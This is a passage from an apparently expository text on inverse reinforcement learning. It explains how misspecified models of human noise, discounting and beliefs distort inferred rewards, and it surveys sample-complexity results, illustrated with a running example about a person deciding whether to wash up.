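Some wrong assumptions about the noise are harmless only in the original environment. Suppose Maya takes the better action on 80 percent of evenings, however large or small its advantage. An observer who assumes the usual soft-optimal formula will get the size of the advantage wrong but still correctly infer the best action in both kitchens. That is enough for a machine that only has to run this kitchen. But if a flatmate moves in, the best action depends on the size of the advantage, which the observer got wrong.

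A wrong discount factor can do more damage, and the resulting error grows with delay. In the kitchen a small mistake hardly matters, because the benefit of washing up arrives the next day. An observer who knows that washing up has a reward of −2 for Maya, but assumes γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, will infer that she values a clean evening 3.03 more than a dirty one, when the true difference is 3. The error is much larger if someone is indifferent between giving up 1 today and gaining a reward in 100 days. With γ = 0.99, that future reward must be worth 2.7, but an observer who assumes γ = 0.95 will infer 169.

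The formula by Cao and colleagues for all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy π shows what happens in general. If the observer assumes γ̃ and the true discount factor is γ, the inferred reward is

λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ̃ × (expected v of the next state)

= [λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)] + (γ − γ̃) × (expected v of the next state).

The part in square brackets produces the observed behaviour at the true discount factor. The rest is a spurious bonus for reaching states with a high v. The bonus disappears when γ̃ is correct, and every reward that fits then reproduces the person's behaviour in the original environment. If γ̃ is even slightly wrong, some rewards that fit do not reproduce that behaviour, because v can be arbitrarily large. If the observer can bound the rewards, v is bounded too, but only loosely when γ̃ is close to 1. At γ̃ = 0.98, the values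 of two states can differ by roughly 50 times the largest difference between rewards. If the true γ is 0.99, the bonus can then be worth half the largest difference between rewards.

Many people do not discount the future by a constant factor. In a standard example given by Shah and colleagues, people offered either $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically prefer the $110, but 30 days later some of them take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. With a constant discount factor, the passage of time would never reverse this choice.

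A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. If the hot water was off, Maya's evening of rest is no evidence that she prefers resting. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that such mistakes can be catastrophic. A learner can also err by treating a demonstration as ordinary behaviour when the person gave it partly to teach the learner.

### When a better model guarantees a better inference

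Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether improving the model of the person always improves the inferred reward. Their learner chooses the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most probable under its model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(actual probability ÷ modelled probability) over the person's actual choices. If Maya washes up on 67 percent of evenings and the model predicts 50 percent, the divergence is about 0.06.

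Hong and colleagues' first result is negative and applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any finite record, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error between the inferred and true θ is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. If θ is near 1, the person gets more reward for high numbers, and if θ is near 0, for low ones. The learner observes a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, and people with such a θ have an unusual tendency to choose numbers extremely close to 1, even though these give them less reward. The interval is so narrow that this tendency hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the divergence is tiny.

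The construction works only if the weakness coincides exactly with the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues also point out that the record is unrepresentative. The recorded number has the highest probability density at that θ, but the person would almost never choose a number so close to 1.

Their positive result needs the log-probability of every action to be a strongly concave function of θ. This means that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0, so it has at most one peak. Then

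expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the states that the person actually visits, at the true θ. Halving the guaranteed error in θ therefore requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

With unlimited data, choosing the θ that makes the observed actions most probable is the same as choosing the θ that minimises the divergence between the person and the model. If θ̃ is this choice and θ* is the true value, the curvature implies that the divergence at θ* exceeds the divergence at θ̃ by at least (c/2) × (squared distance between θ̃ and θ*). The divergence at θ̃ can't be negative, so this product is at most the divergence at θ*, which gives the bound. Hong and colleagues require the curvature of both the person's policy and the learner's model, but this proof uses only the model's.

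The condition is realistic for some problems but not others. It requires that, as θ increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. For instance, making chocolate more rewarding should never push someone who already prefers it towards vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action for low and high values of θ but not for values in between.

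Even when the condition holds, c can be so small that the bound is of little use. For a choice between two options at λ = 1, where θ is the difference in reward, the curvature is the product of the two options' probabilities. This is 0.25 when both are equally likely, but only about 0.001 when the person takes one of them once in 1,100 evenings. If two rewards produce the same behaviour in the model, as Maya's and Tom's do, there is no curvature between them. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward can be identified from the data.

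This is also why their result doesn't contradict the sensitivity to a wrong discount factor. They prove that the divergence caused by such an error is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ| ÷ [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ)].

With two actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the bound on the divergence is 200. A divergence of 200 would be enormous, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

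In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the learner's model of the person. Some experiments used simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping on a grid or were too impatient. Others used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer the pad's position. Ten people played, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model moved from near-optimal piloting towards the way the players actually piloted.

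This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the learner had to infer just one number and the experimenters improved its model by blending in the correct answer. In practice, researchers who improve a model of human behaviour can't move it directly towards the truth, and may fix one bias while introducing another.

### Errors that help the observer

A bias can even make a person's reward easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, then inferred their rewards using an exact model of each bias. In small random environments, seven of the eight types of irrationality tested led to better inferences than perfect rationality did, for at least one strength of the bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

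A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues used four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the gap between two cars under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing about her reward (0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39). A driver who planned three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed but otherwise left the road to overtake, so the observer learned 0.70 nats.

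Maya and Tom show the same effect. At γ = 0.9, both wash up on 67 percent of evenings. If they ignored future rewards entirely (γ = 0), Maya would wash up on 12 percent of evenings and Tom still on 67, so an observer who knew they ignored the future could easily tell which was which.

If washing up itself has a reward of −2 for Maya, an observer who saw her do it on 12 percent of evenings and wrongly assumed that she looks ahead as usual would conclude that a clean kitchen is worth nothing to her. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a biased person as noisily rational was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This is because a wrong model can make the observer confident of the wrong reward, while the prior spreads its probability over many.

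When the observer assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often inferred the reward much better than when it assumed noisy rationality. Even modelling one form of short-sightedness as another helped. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that smaller errors in the model lead to smaller errors in the inferred reward. But to learn more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one, the observer still needs a precise model of the bias.

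Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulations because testing an inference on real people requires knowing those people's true rewards. An experimenter could learn these only by making assumptions about how people's behaviour or answers relate to what they want. If those assumptions were wrong, the test would not reveal it.

### Preferences and beliefs

Some apparent preferences come from false beliefs. Suppose a driver takes a coast road that is ten minutes longer than the main road. She may like the view, or she may have misread the map and think the coast road is faster. A navigation system should send her along the coast next time only if she likes the view.

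Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. The student didn't want this outcome, but underestimated the work. An observer who assumes that people's errors are only random has no reason to prefer this explanation to the opposite one, in which the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

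The two explanations can imply opposite rewards. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. She acts rationally in both cases, but on different beliefs about Bob's cards. Inspecting her thought process could reveal her motive, but only if the observer could tell which part of it represents the odds and which represents Bob's confidence.

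Rawat and Rust describe both IRL and its counterpart in economics as inferring the preferences of people who maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about the results of their actions. The standard calculation assumes that these beliefs match the actual transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. This assumption is reasonable for someone who has faced the same situation many times, but much less so for someone whose situation has just changed.

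An observer needs to see changed situations to tell Maya from Tom. Suppose the flatmate moves in and washes up on half the evenings when Maya rests, but she hasn't noticed and still believes that resting leads to a dirty kitchen. She will go on washing up on 67 percent of evenings. An observer who assumes that she knows the flatmate's habits will compare the two records and infer Tom's reward exactly. If she instead overestimates the flatmate's help, expecting it on 80 percent of evenings, she will wash up on only 19 percent. The observer will then infer that a clean evening is worth 4.8 more to her than a dirty one, when the true figure is 3, and that washing up costs her 3.6, when the true figure is 2.

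With D for the advantage of a clean evening, e for the effort of washing up, and q for the chance of help that Maya expects, the second record shows only that

0.9 × (1 − q) × D − e

has a certain value. The first record gives 0.9D − e. That makes two equations for three unknowns, so the observer needs one more piece of information. If D and e are known from elsewhere, Maya's choices reveal q. The observer could also ask her how often she expects the flatmate to wash up, provided that her answer matches the belief she acts on.

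A third possibility is to correct the belief and see what changes. If someone tells Maya how often the flatmate washes up, and she believes it, her frequency will fall from 67 to 34 percent, while Tom's will stay the same. Similarly, the navigation system could show the driver both travel times before she sets off. If she then takes the main road, she had probably misread the map. If she still takes the coast road, she more likely chose it for the view, unless she distrusts the times on the screen.

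## How many human choices must be observed

Suppose an observer knows where every action leads, that the person is soft-optimal, and the value of λ. The observer still has to estimate how often the person takes each action, and a finite record gives only approximate frequencies. The number of choices needed depends heavily on how carefully the person chooses.

### One choice between two options

Take the simplest case, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options and the choice has no later consequences. The better option is worth Δ more. A soft-optimal person picks the worse one with frequency p = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/λ)), so Δ = λ log[(1 − p)/p]. An observer who has seen n independent choices can put the recorded frequency into this formula. The error in the result follows in three steps:

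1. The recorded frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), like any proportion.
2. A small error in p changes log[(1 − p)/p] by that error divided by p(1 − p).
3. The estimate of Δ therefore has a standard error of λ/√(n p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to a target η and solving for n gives

n = λ² ÷ (η² p(1 − p)).

This result comes from applying textbook statistics to the soft-optimal formula, not from the IRL literature. The table gives values for Δ = 1 and η = 0.1. Its last column is the number of choices needed for the option chosen more often to be the better one with 95 percent probability.

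| λ | How often the person picks the worse option | Choices needed to measure the gap | Choices needed to find the better option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 600 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 240 | 3 |
| 1 | 27% | 510 | 11 |
| 5 | 45% | 10,100 | 270 |

As λ increases, the number of choices needed to measure the gap falls to a minimum of about 230 at λ = 0.42, where the person picks the worse option 8 percent of the time, and then rises. At λ = 0.1 the person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices, and the observer can judge the size of the gap only from how rare these mistakes are. At λ = 5 the frequency is so close to one half that misjudging it by one percentage point shifts the estimate of Δ by 0.2, compared with 0.05 at λ = 1.

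The figure of 22,000 is only a rough guide, because a record of that length contains one slip on average. More than a third of such records contain none, and the formula then gives an infinite gap. After 22,000 choices without a slip, the observer can still be 95 percent confident that the gap is at least 0.89.

Finding the better option gets steadily harder as λ rises. A very careful person is therefore the best person to copy, but is one of the worst for measuring how strong a preference is, because someone who never picks the worse option reveals little about how much worse it is. This is a problem for a machine that has to make trade-offs. To decide whether a dishwasher is worth its price to Maya, it needs to know how much she dislikes washing up.

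All these figures assume that λ is known. If the true λ is 1 and the observer assumes 1.2, the estimate of Δ converges on 1.2 instead of its true value of 1, and observing more choices makes the observer more confident in the wrong number.

### Situations that rarely arise

With many states, the observer needs to see enough choices in each one. When the kitchen is dirty, Maya's gap between washing up and resting is 0.7, so at λ = 1 the formula requires about 450 dirty-kitchen evenings to measure that gap to within 0.1. Her kitchen is dirty only on evenings after she has rested, which is a third of the time, so the observer has to watch for about 1,360 evenings, or nearly four years.

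For a careful Maya, the two difficulties multiply. At λ = 0.1, the formula requires about 1,100 dirty evenings, but only one evening in 1,100 is dirty, so collecting them would take 1.2 million evenings, or more than 3,000 years.

A state that never appears in the record provides no information about what the person would do there. How many separate records does it take for every state that the person ever visits to appear at least once? Suppose the rarest of S such states appears in a fraction c of records. The chance that N independent records all miss it is (1 − c)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−cN). The chance of missing any of the S states is then at most S exp(−cN), so

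N = log(S/δ) ÷ c

records are enough to see them all with probability at least 1 − δ. With 20 states, the rarest of which appears in 1 percent of records, 600 records are enough for 95 percent confidence.

### Averaging the rewards that fit

Many rewards fit even a complete record of a person's choices, so bounding the number of observations requires choosing a target for the estimate to approach. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the average of these rewards, which they call the centroid.

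Averaging makes sense if a machine must choose the policy for a new environment with the lowest average regret over all the rewards that fit. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the candidates equals its value under their average, the centroid. The best achievable value under each candidate doesn't depend on the machine's choice, so the machine minimises its average regret by planning for the centroid alone.

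The feasible reward set is unbounded, so the average depends on where one cuts it off. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They instead limit the size of the value function and of the long-run losses from inferior actions, and prove that every policy then gets equal weight in the original environment. They note that this may not hold in a new one.

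Under these limits, the centroid of the rewards that fit a soft-optimal person is λ log π(a | s). Cao and colleagues proved that every such reward is λ log π(a | s) plus a shaping term, which depends on a free value v for each state. The limits let v range symmetrically around zero in each state, so the shaping terms average to zero. For a perfectly optimal person, the centroid in the states she visits is 1 for the action she takes and 0 for the others, after rescaling.

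At λ = 1, Maya's centroid is therefore Tom's reward minus a constant. If she followed it after the flatmate moved in, she would wash up every evening. Starting from a clean kitchen, that would be worth 10 by her actual reward, compared with 16.5 for always resting.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show a similar tendency. They inferred rewards from movement on a ten-by-ten grid, then planned for a grid where left was swapped with right and up with down. The resulting policies mostly repeated the actions the person had taken on the original grid. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already found that the logarithm of the policy can be a poor reward in new environments. They recommend the centroid only for a learner with no further information, and even then it is good only on average over the candidates, not necessarily for any particular person.

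The number of records needed to estimate the centroid depends on coverage. For a perfectly optimal person who always takes the same action in a given state, one visit per state is enough, so log(S/δ)/c records give the centroid exactly. For a soft-optimal person, Lazzati and Metelli prove that

N = 16 log²(4SA/δ) ÷ (c ε² π_min)

records are enough to estimate every log π(a | s) to within ε, where A is the number of actions and π_min is a known lower limit on the probability of any action. Each record must have at least as many steps as there are states. Rare states make c small and rare actions make π_min small, so a careful person increases the bound twice over.

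The bound shows which factors matter, but it greatly overestimates how many records are needed. Suppose each record covers a week of Maya's evenings and starts with a clean kitchen. At λ = 1, 91 percent of these weeks include a dirty kitchen. For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the bound requires about 177,000 weeks, while a direct calculation for her kitchen gives about 1,100. Both figures count only the first visit to each state in a record. Lazzati and Metelli do this to simplify the proof, but in practice they would count every visit.

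### Matching behaviour without finding the reward

A learner that only has to do as well as the person, in the same environment, doesn't need to identify the person's reward. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm only has to match the person's discounted total of each known feature. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents this matching as a replacement for the original problem of recovering the reward weights.

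With k features, each between 0 and 1, the only quantities to estimate from the person are k averages. Abbeel and Ng prove that

m = 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough for a policy that earns at most ε less than the person, with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The proof runs as follows:

1. The discounted total of a feature lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded numbers can stray from its expected value, shows that with m demonstrations all k averages are within ε/(2√k) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ.
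2. The distance between the estimated and true lists of averages is then at most ε/2.
3. The algorithm stops when its policy is within ε/2 of the estimated list, and so within ε of the true one.
4. The difference in reward between the two policies is the weighted sum of the differences in their feature totals. With weights of the assumed size, it can't exceed ε.

The last step holds whatever the person's weights are. If the features are clean evenings and evenings of washing up, Maya and Tom have the same total for each feature, and a policy that matches those totals does as well as Maya by her reward and as well as Tom by his. The guarantee doesn't cover the kitchen with the flatmate.

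Suppose there are 15 features and the learner may lose up to 10 percent of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total reward. For 95 percent confidence, the bound is 2 × 15 ÷ 0.01 × log 600, or about 19,200 demonstrations. Halving the permitted loss would quadruple the bound. The bound does not depend on the number of states, which is an advantage over copying the person's choices state by state.

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 regions with one reward value per region. It came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in cells it had seen and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. The algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when it was told which regions had nonzero rewards, but not how large those rewards were.

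In a highway simulation with 15 features, a single two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles was enough for the learned drivers to imitate every style recognisably. Some styles were deliberately dangerous, such as hitting as many cars as possible. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8 percent of the time in the right lane and the learned driver 60.4 percent. The match was looser in the collision style, where the demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane and the learned driver 32 percent.

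The driving experiment used one demonstration, far fewer than the bound of 19,200. The bound has to hold for every environment, including those where demonstrations vary greatly, whereas a two-minute drive passes many cars in similar traffic, so its averages are probably already quite stable. The test was also lenient, because nobody had specified a true reward. Abbeel and Ng therefore couldn't calculate how much of it the learned drivers earned, and they picked the final policies by inspection.

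The bound assumes that the listed features capture the reward. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features miss part of the reward, the guarantee weakens in proportion to that part, and more demonstrations can't make up for the missing features.

### How quickly the error falls

Weights on known features can also be the target of the inference, provided that the record determines them. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study n independent records of a person with d such weights. The learner knows the transition probabilities and λ, and looks for weights under which a soft-optimal person would have the recorded feature totals on average. They measure the error in two ways:

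- The behavioural error is the KL divergence between the records that the person produces and those that the learned policy produces. It covers whole sequences of states and actions, not single choices.
- The error in the weights is squared and multiplied by the curvature of the learner's loss function. An error counts for more if it changes behaviour more.

Both errors fall in proportion to 1/n once n is large enough, though the first falls only to the divergence that would remain with the best weights. The error bounds in earlier IRL guarantees fell only in proportion to 1/√n. Reducing the guaranteed divergence to a hundredth of its value takes 100 times as many records at the new rate, but 10,000 times as many at the old one.

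If the person is soft-optimal and the environment is deterministic, the weight error is about λd/n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant or logarithmic factor, even if it starts with a rough estimate of the weights.

The choice between two options is a special case with one weight, Δ. Its curvature is p(1 − p)/λ. Dividing λ/n by this gives a squared error of λ²/(n p(1 − p)) in Δ itself, as in the formula for n above. The faster rate therefore doesn't remove the U shape, although the way of measuring error can hide it. After 100 choices with Δ = 1, the curvature-weighted error is 0.001 at λ = 0.1 and 0.005 at λ = 0.5, which makes the careful chooser look easier to measure. In units of reward, the standard errors are about 1.5 and 0.15. (With so few choices, the first figure mainly shows that the gap can't be measured yet.)

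The result assumes that the weights are identifiable, meaning that every change in them changes behaviour. Unlike the same researchers' earlier guarantee for recovering weights, it doesn't require the person to visit every state regularly. If the person isn't soft-optimal, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights, which may not be the person's own.

Chance in the environment makes estimation harder. Suppose washing up sometimes fails to leave Maya's kitchen clean. A run of bad luck lowers the number of clean evenings in her record, and a learner that matches feature totals may wrongly conclude that she cares less about cleanliness. A learner could avoid this by choosing the weights that make her actions most probable, given the states she was in. But that optimization problem can have several local optima, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm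 achieves the best possible accuracy in such environments. More data would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't solve the computational problem.

They also compare IRL with direct copying. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that copying achieves the same d/n rate if a formula with d weights describes the person's policy. IRL needs fewer records when the reward has a simple formula and the policy does not. For example, a driver's reward may have only two weights, one for speed and one for safety, but the driver's decisions depend on the position of every nearby car.

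In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) don't assume that the features of the reward are known. Their learner estimates the policy from one long record of N steps. Among the rewards that fit this policy, it then selects the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the person visits it. They measure the error as the average squared difference from this reward, with the same weighting, so mistakes in rarely visited states add little to the error.

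Their main bound assumes that the learner knows λ, γ and the transition probabilities. It also depends on three properties of the problem:

- The record must gradually forget where it started. The mixing time τ measures how many steps this takes.
- Every policy that the learner considers must give each action at least some minimum probability.
- The set of policies must not be too complex. A number D, which plays the role of the number of adjustable parameters, measures its complexity.

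Apart from logarithmic factors, the squared error is then at most proportional to

λ² × (misfit + Dτ/N),

where the misfit shows how far the person's policy is from the nearest one that the learner considers. N steps are thus worth about N/τ independent ones. That makes little difference in Maya's kitchen, where tonight's choice settles tomorrow's state whatever happened before. It would make a large difference for decisions about where to live, because someone who moves every ten years spends most evenings in the same situation as the evening before.

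If the misfit is zero, halving the typical error in the reward takes about four times as much data. A learner that can't assume a simple policy needs far more. For states described by d continuous variables, Belomestny and colleagues assume only that the Q-function is smooth, with a smoothness b that corresponds roughly to the number of times one can differentiate it. The squared error then falls as

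N to the power −2b/(2b + d),

again apart from logarithmic factors. With b = 2, halving the typical error takes 16 times as much data for four variables and 256 times as much for twelve. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no cleverer method could avoid this growth in the worst case. The lower bound applies even if the learner already knows the shaping term.

These rates describe how quickly an estimate approaches the selected reward, not the person's own. For Maya at λ = 1, the selection rule gives the following rewards:

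| | Clean, wash up | Clean, rest | Dirty, wash up | Dirty, rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya's reward | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Selected reward | 0.24 | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.49 |

Under the selected reward, a clean evening is worth only 0.35 more than a dirty one, and washing up is mildly pleasant. This reward reproduces her behaviour perfectly while she lives alone. When she shares the kitchen with the flatmate, it predicts that she will wash up on 63 percent of evenings, but she does so on 34 percent. A longer record of her evenings alone would only bring the estimate closer to 63 percent. If the learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities, this adds further errors.

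## How much must be known about the environment

Suppose an observer knows Maya's exact policy, which is to wash up every evening, but has never seen what happens to the kitchen when she rests. It may stay dirty, or a flatmate the observer has never met may sometimes wash up instead.

What Maya's habit reveals depends on where the alternative leads. Let her effort be 2, let D again be the advantage of a clean evening, and let q be the chance that the kitchen is clean the day after she rests. Washing up is then optimal if

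0.9 × (1 − q) × D ≥ 2.

D must be at least 2.2 if q is 0, 4.4 if q is 0.5, and 22 if q is 0.9. The same habit could therefore come from a moderate or very strong preference for a clean kitchen. To find out q, someone has to leave the washing-up and look at the kitchen the next day.

### Estimating the whole feasible set

Metelli and colleagues study how much of this experimenting a learner needs under very favourable conditions. The learner has a generative model, which means it can pick any state, action and step and see a sampled next state without having to reach the chosen state. The person acts optimally and makes H decisions, with no discounting. All rewards lie between −1 and 1.

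The learner turns the sampled outcomes into estimated transition probabilities and puts these into the explicit formula for the feasible reward set. To measure how far the resulting set is from the true one, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance:

1. For each reward function in the true set, find the closest one in the estimated set. The distance between two reward functions is their largest difference for any state, action and step.
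2. Take the largest of these distances.
3. Repeat both steps with the two sets swapped, and keep the larger result.

Suppose only D is unknown and it can't exceed 10. If the true set runs from 2.2 to 10 and the estimated set from 4.4 to 10, the Hausdorff distance is 2.2, because the closest estimated value to 2.2 is 4.4. The distance is measured from each set to the other because a learner could otherwise score perfectly by returning a single correct reward (if only the estimated rewards were checked against the true set) or every conceivable reward (if only the true rewards were checked against the estimated set).

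Small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in this set. Keeping the losses and values in the formula but substituting the estimated probabilities gives a reward that makes the same policy optimal in the estimated environment. This reward differs from the original only in the expected value of the next state. Since no value exceeds H, the difference is at most H times the summed error in the probabilities of an action's outcomes.

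The new reward may lie slightly outside the range from −1 to 1. Dividing it by 1 + x brings it back into that range without changing the optimal policy, and the result is within 2x/(1 + x) of the original reward. With H = 20 and a summed error of 0.001, every reward in the true set therefore has a counterpart in the estimated set within 0.04 of it.

This calculation assumes the policy is known. One observation per state reveals a deterministic policy, so nearly all the data the learner needs are about the environment.

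An error of ε in the reward can add up, because it can recur at every step. Metelli and colleagues prove that a machine that plans perfectly over H steps, using a reward that is wrong by ε, may lose up to 2Hε of the person's total reward. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the loss can reach 4 out of a maximum possible total of 20.

### Why some environments take so long to learn

Metelli and colleagues prove that, for the hardest environments with S states and A actions, every algorithm needs a number of samples of order

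H³SA(log(1/δ) + S) ÷ ε².

The H³ becomes H² if each action has the same transition probabilities at every step, because the learner can pool samples from different steps. The proof combines two kinds of environment.

One kind contains an action that may differ slightly from the others. Suppose every action in some state leads to one of two rooms, left or right, where the person then stays. The two rooms are equally likely, except that one action may lead to the right room with probability ½ + η. The person never takes this action.

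If the odds are even for every action, future rewards cancel out when the actions are compared, so the person's usual action must have at least as high an immediate reward as the alternative. Suppose instead that the alternative deviates from even odds, and that each step gives a reward of −1 in the right-hand room and 1 in the left-hand room. The alternative is then worse by 2η for every remaining step, so the usual action can still be optimal if its immediate reward is lower by up to that total.

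No such reward belongs to the feasible set for even odds. Reaching that set requires moving the two immediate rewards towards each other until they are equal, which changes each by η times the number of remaining steps. To estimate the set to within ε, a learner must therefore detect a deviation from even odds of about 2ε/H.

For H = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51.2 percent of the time. With δ = 1/32, that takes at least about 1,900 tosses on average. The learner must run this test for nearly every action in nearly every state, even if no action deviates, because it has to rule out each possible deviation. These tests account for the factors SA and log(1/δ), and the size of the deviation accounts for H²/ε².

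The other kind of environment accounts for the extra S. In it, the person's usual action leads to each of many next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of those states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the learner doesn't know which half is which. With 80 next states, Metelli and colleagues' argument shows that there are at least 65,536 patterns that differ enough from one another to produce clearly different feasible sets.

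Identifying one pattern out of 65,536 takes 16 bits of information, or the answers to 16 yes-or-no questions. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to the number of next states, but each sample provides only a tiny fraction of a bit. The number of samples needed for each action therefore grows with S, even if the learner only has to be right half the time.

The extra S arises because the learner must cover all rewards at once. For one fixed reward, it only needs the average value of the next state, which it can estimate without learning every transition probability accurately. But two transition laws with the same average under one reward can have very different averages under another, so recovering the whole feasible set requires learning the entire distribution of next states.

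### Matching orders and very different numbers

A simple algorithm matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, so cleverer sampling could improve on it in the worst case only by such factors. The algorithm tries every action in every state equally often. After each round, it computes how far the estimated set could still be from the true one, and it stops when this distance falls below ε.

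Those factors can be enormous. Take 100 states, four actions, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, with the same transition probabilities at every step. The stated lower bound is

(1/512) × H²SA/ε² × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5),

which comes to about 680,000 samples. The guarantee for uniform sampling is about 1.5 × 10¹¹, or some 390 million tries of each action in each state.

Most of the lower figure comes from the S/5 term, whose detailed proof assumes at least 131 steps and so doesn't cover H = 20. At H = 20, the environments with a single deviating action alone require about 540,000 samples, so "over half a million" still holds.

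The upper figure exceeds the stated lower one by a factor of about 230,000. The leading constants, 8 and 1/512, account for a factor of 4,096, and the terms in brackets account for the rest. The two bounds grow in nearly the same way; for example, halving ε roughly quadruples both. But they give little indication of whether this problem takes a million samples or a hundred billion.

Textbook statistics suggests that the number of tries actually needed depends greatly on the environment. If every action could lead to any of the 100 states with equal probability, roughly 10 million tries of each would typically make the estimated probabilities accurate enough, or 4 billion in total. If every action had just two equally likely outcomes, roughly 100,000 tries of each would be enough. Metelli and colleagues analyze only the worst case and leave open how to describe the environments that need fewer.

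### When extra assumptions magnify errors

The feasible set contains so many rewards that small errors in the transition probabilities change it little. Researchers often restrict the set to reduce the ambiguity or simplify the calculation, but Metelli and colleagues show that three common restrictions can turn a tiny error in the transition probabilities into a large error in the reward.

If the reward depends only on the state, a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person chooses an action that leads to a garden with probability 50.1 percent and otherwise to a cellar, over an alternative with even odds. The garden must then be at least as good as the cellar. A learner that estimates the first probability as 49.9 percent will conclude the opposite. If the garden is worth 1 and the cellar −1, the closest reward consistent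 with the learner's estimate gives both states 0, so it is wrong by 1 for each. The error stays this large however close the true and estimated probabilities are, as long as they fall on opposite sides of one half.

A reward that can depend on the action avoids this problem. The learner can keep the garden at 1 and the cellar at −1, and explain the choice by adding 0.002 to the immediate reward of the chosen action.

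If the reward is assumed to stay the same over time, a small error in the learner's model of the environment can change which rewards fit a person's behavior. Suppose a person makes two decisions, each between working and relaxing. They relax at the last decision, so relaxing must have at least as high an immediate reward as working. They work at the first, so working must improve their prospects. If working gives them a slightly better than even chance of staying where they are, and relaxing gives an even chance, then their current place must be at least as good at the last decision as the other place. But if the learner estimates the chance of staying after working as slightly below one half, it must conclude that the other place is at least as good. In Metelli and colleagues' numerical version, the rewards are 1 and ½, and the closest reward in the estimated set differs from the true one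 by at least ¼.

If the reward could change between the two decisions, a small bonus for working on the first day would account for the error. The same assumption, that the reward stays constant, allowed an observer to infer Maya's effort from her last evening before moving out.

Some methods accept a reward only if the observed action beats every alternative by a minimum margin. Suppose the chosen action has a 51 percent chance of leading to a permanently good state, the alternative has a 50 percent chance, and 100 steps follow. With rewards between −1 and 1, the chosen action can be better by up to 2 immediately and by up to another 2 over the remaining steps. A learner that requires a margin of 4 will find a suitable reward if it has the correct probabilities. If it estimates both at 50 percent, the largest possible margin is 2, so no reward qualifies.

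These cases are deliberately awkward, and Metelli and colleagues don't say how common they are. The cases show that an assumption can make the reward easier to identify with perfect knowledge of the environment but harder to estimate without that knowledge.

### Finding one reward that works

In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) set the learner an easier goal, which is to find just one reward function under which the observed policy is optimal in the true environment.

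If the reward could depend on the action, the learner could find a reward that makes the person's behavior optimal without any data about the environment. It could assign 0 to the actions the person takes and −1 to all others, regardless of where they lead. Komanduru and Honorio's rewards depend only on the state, so the learner has to know which states each action makes more likely.

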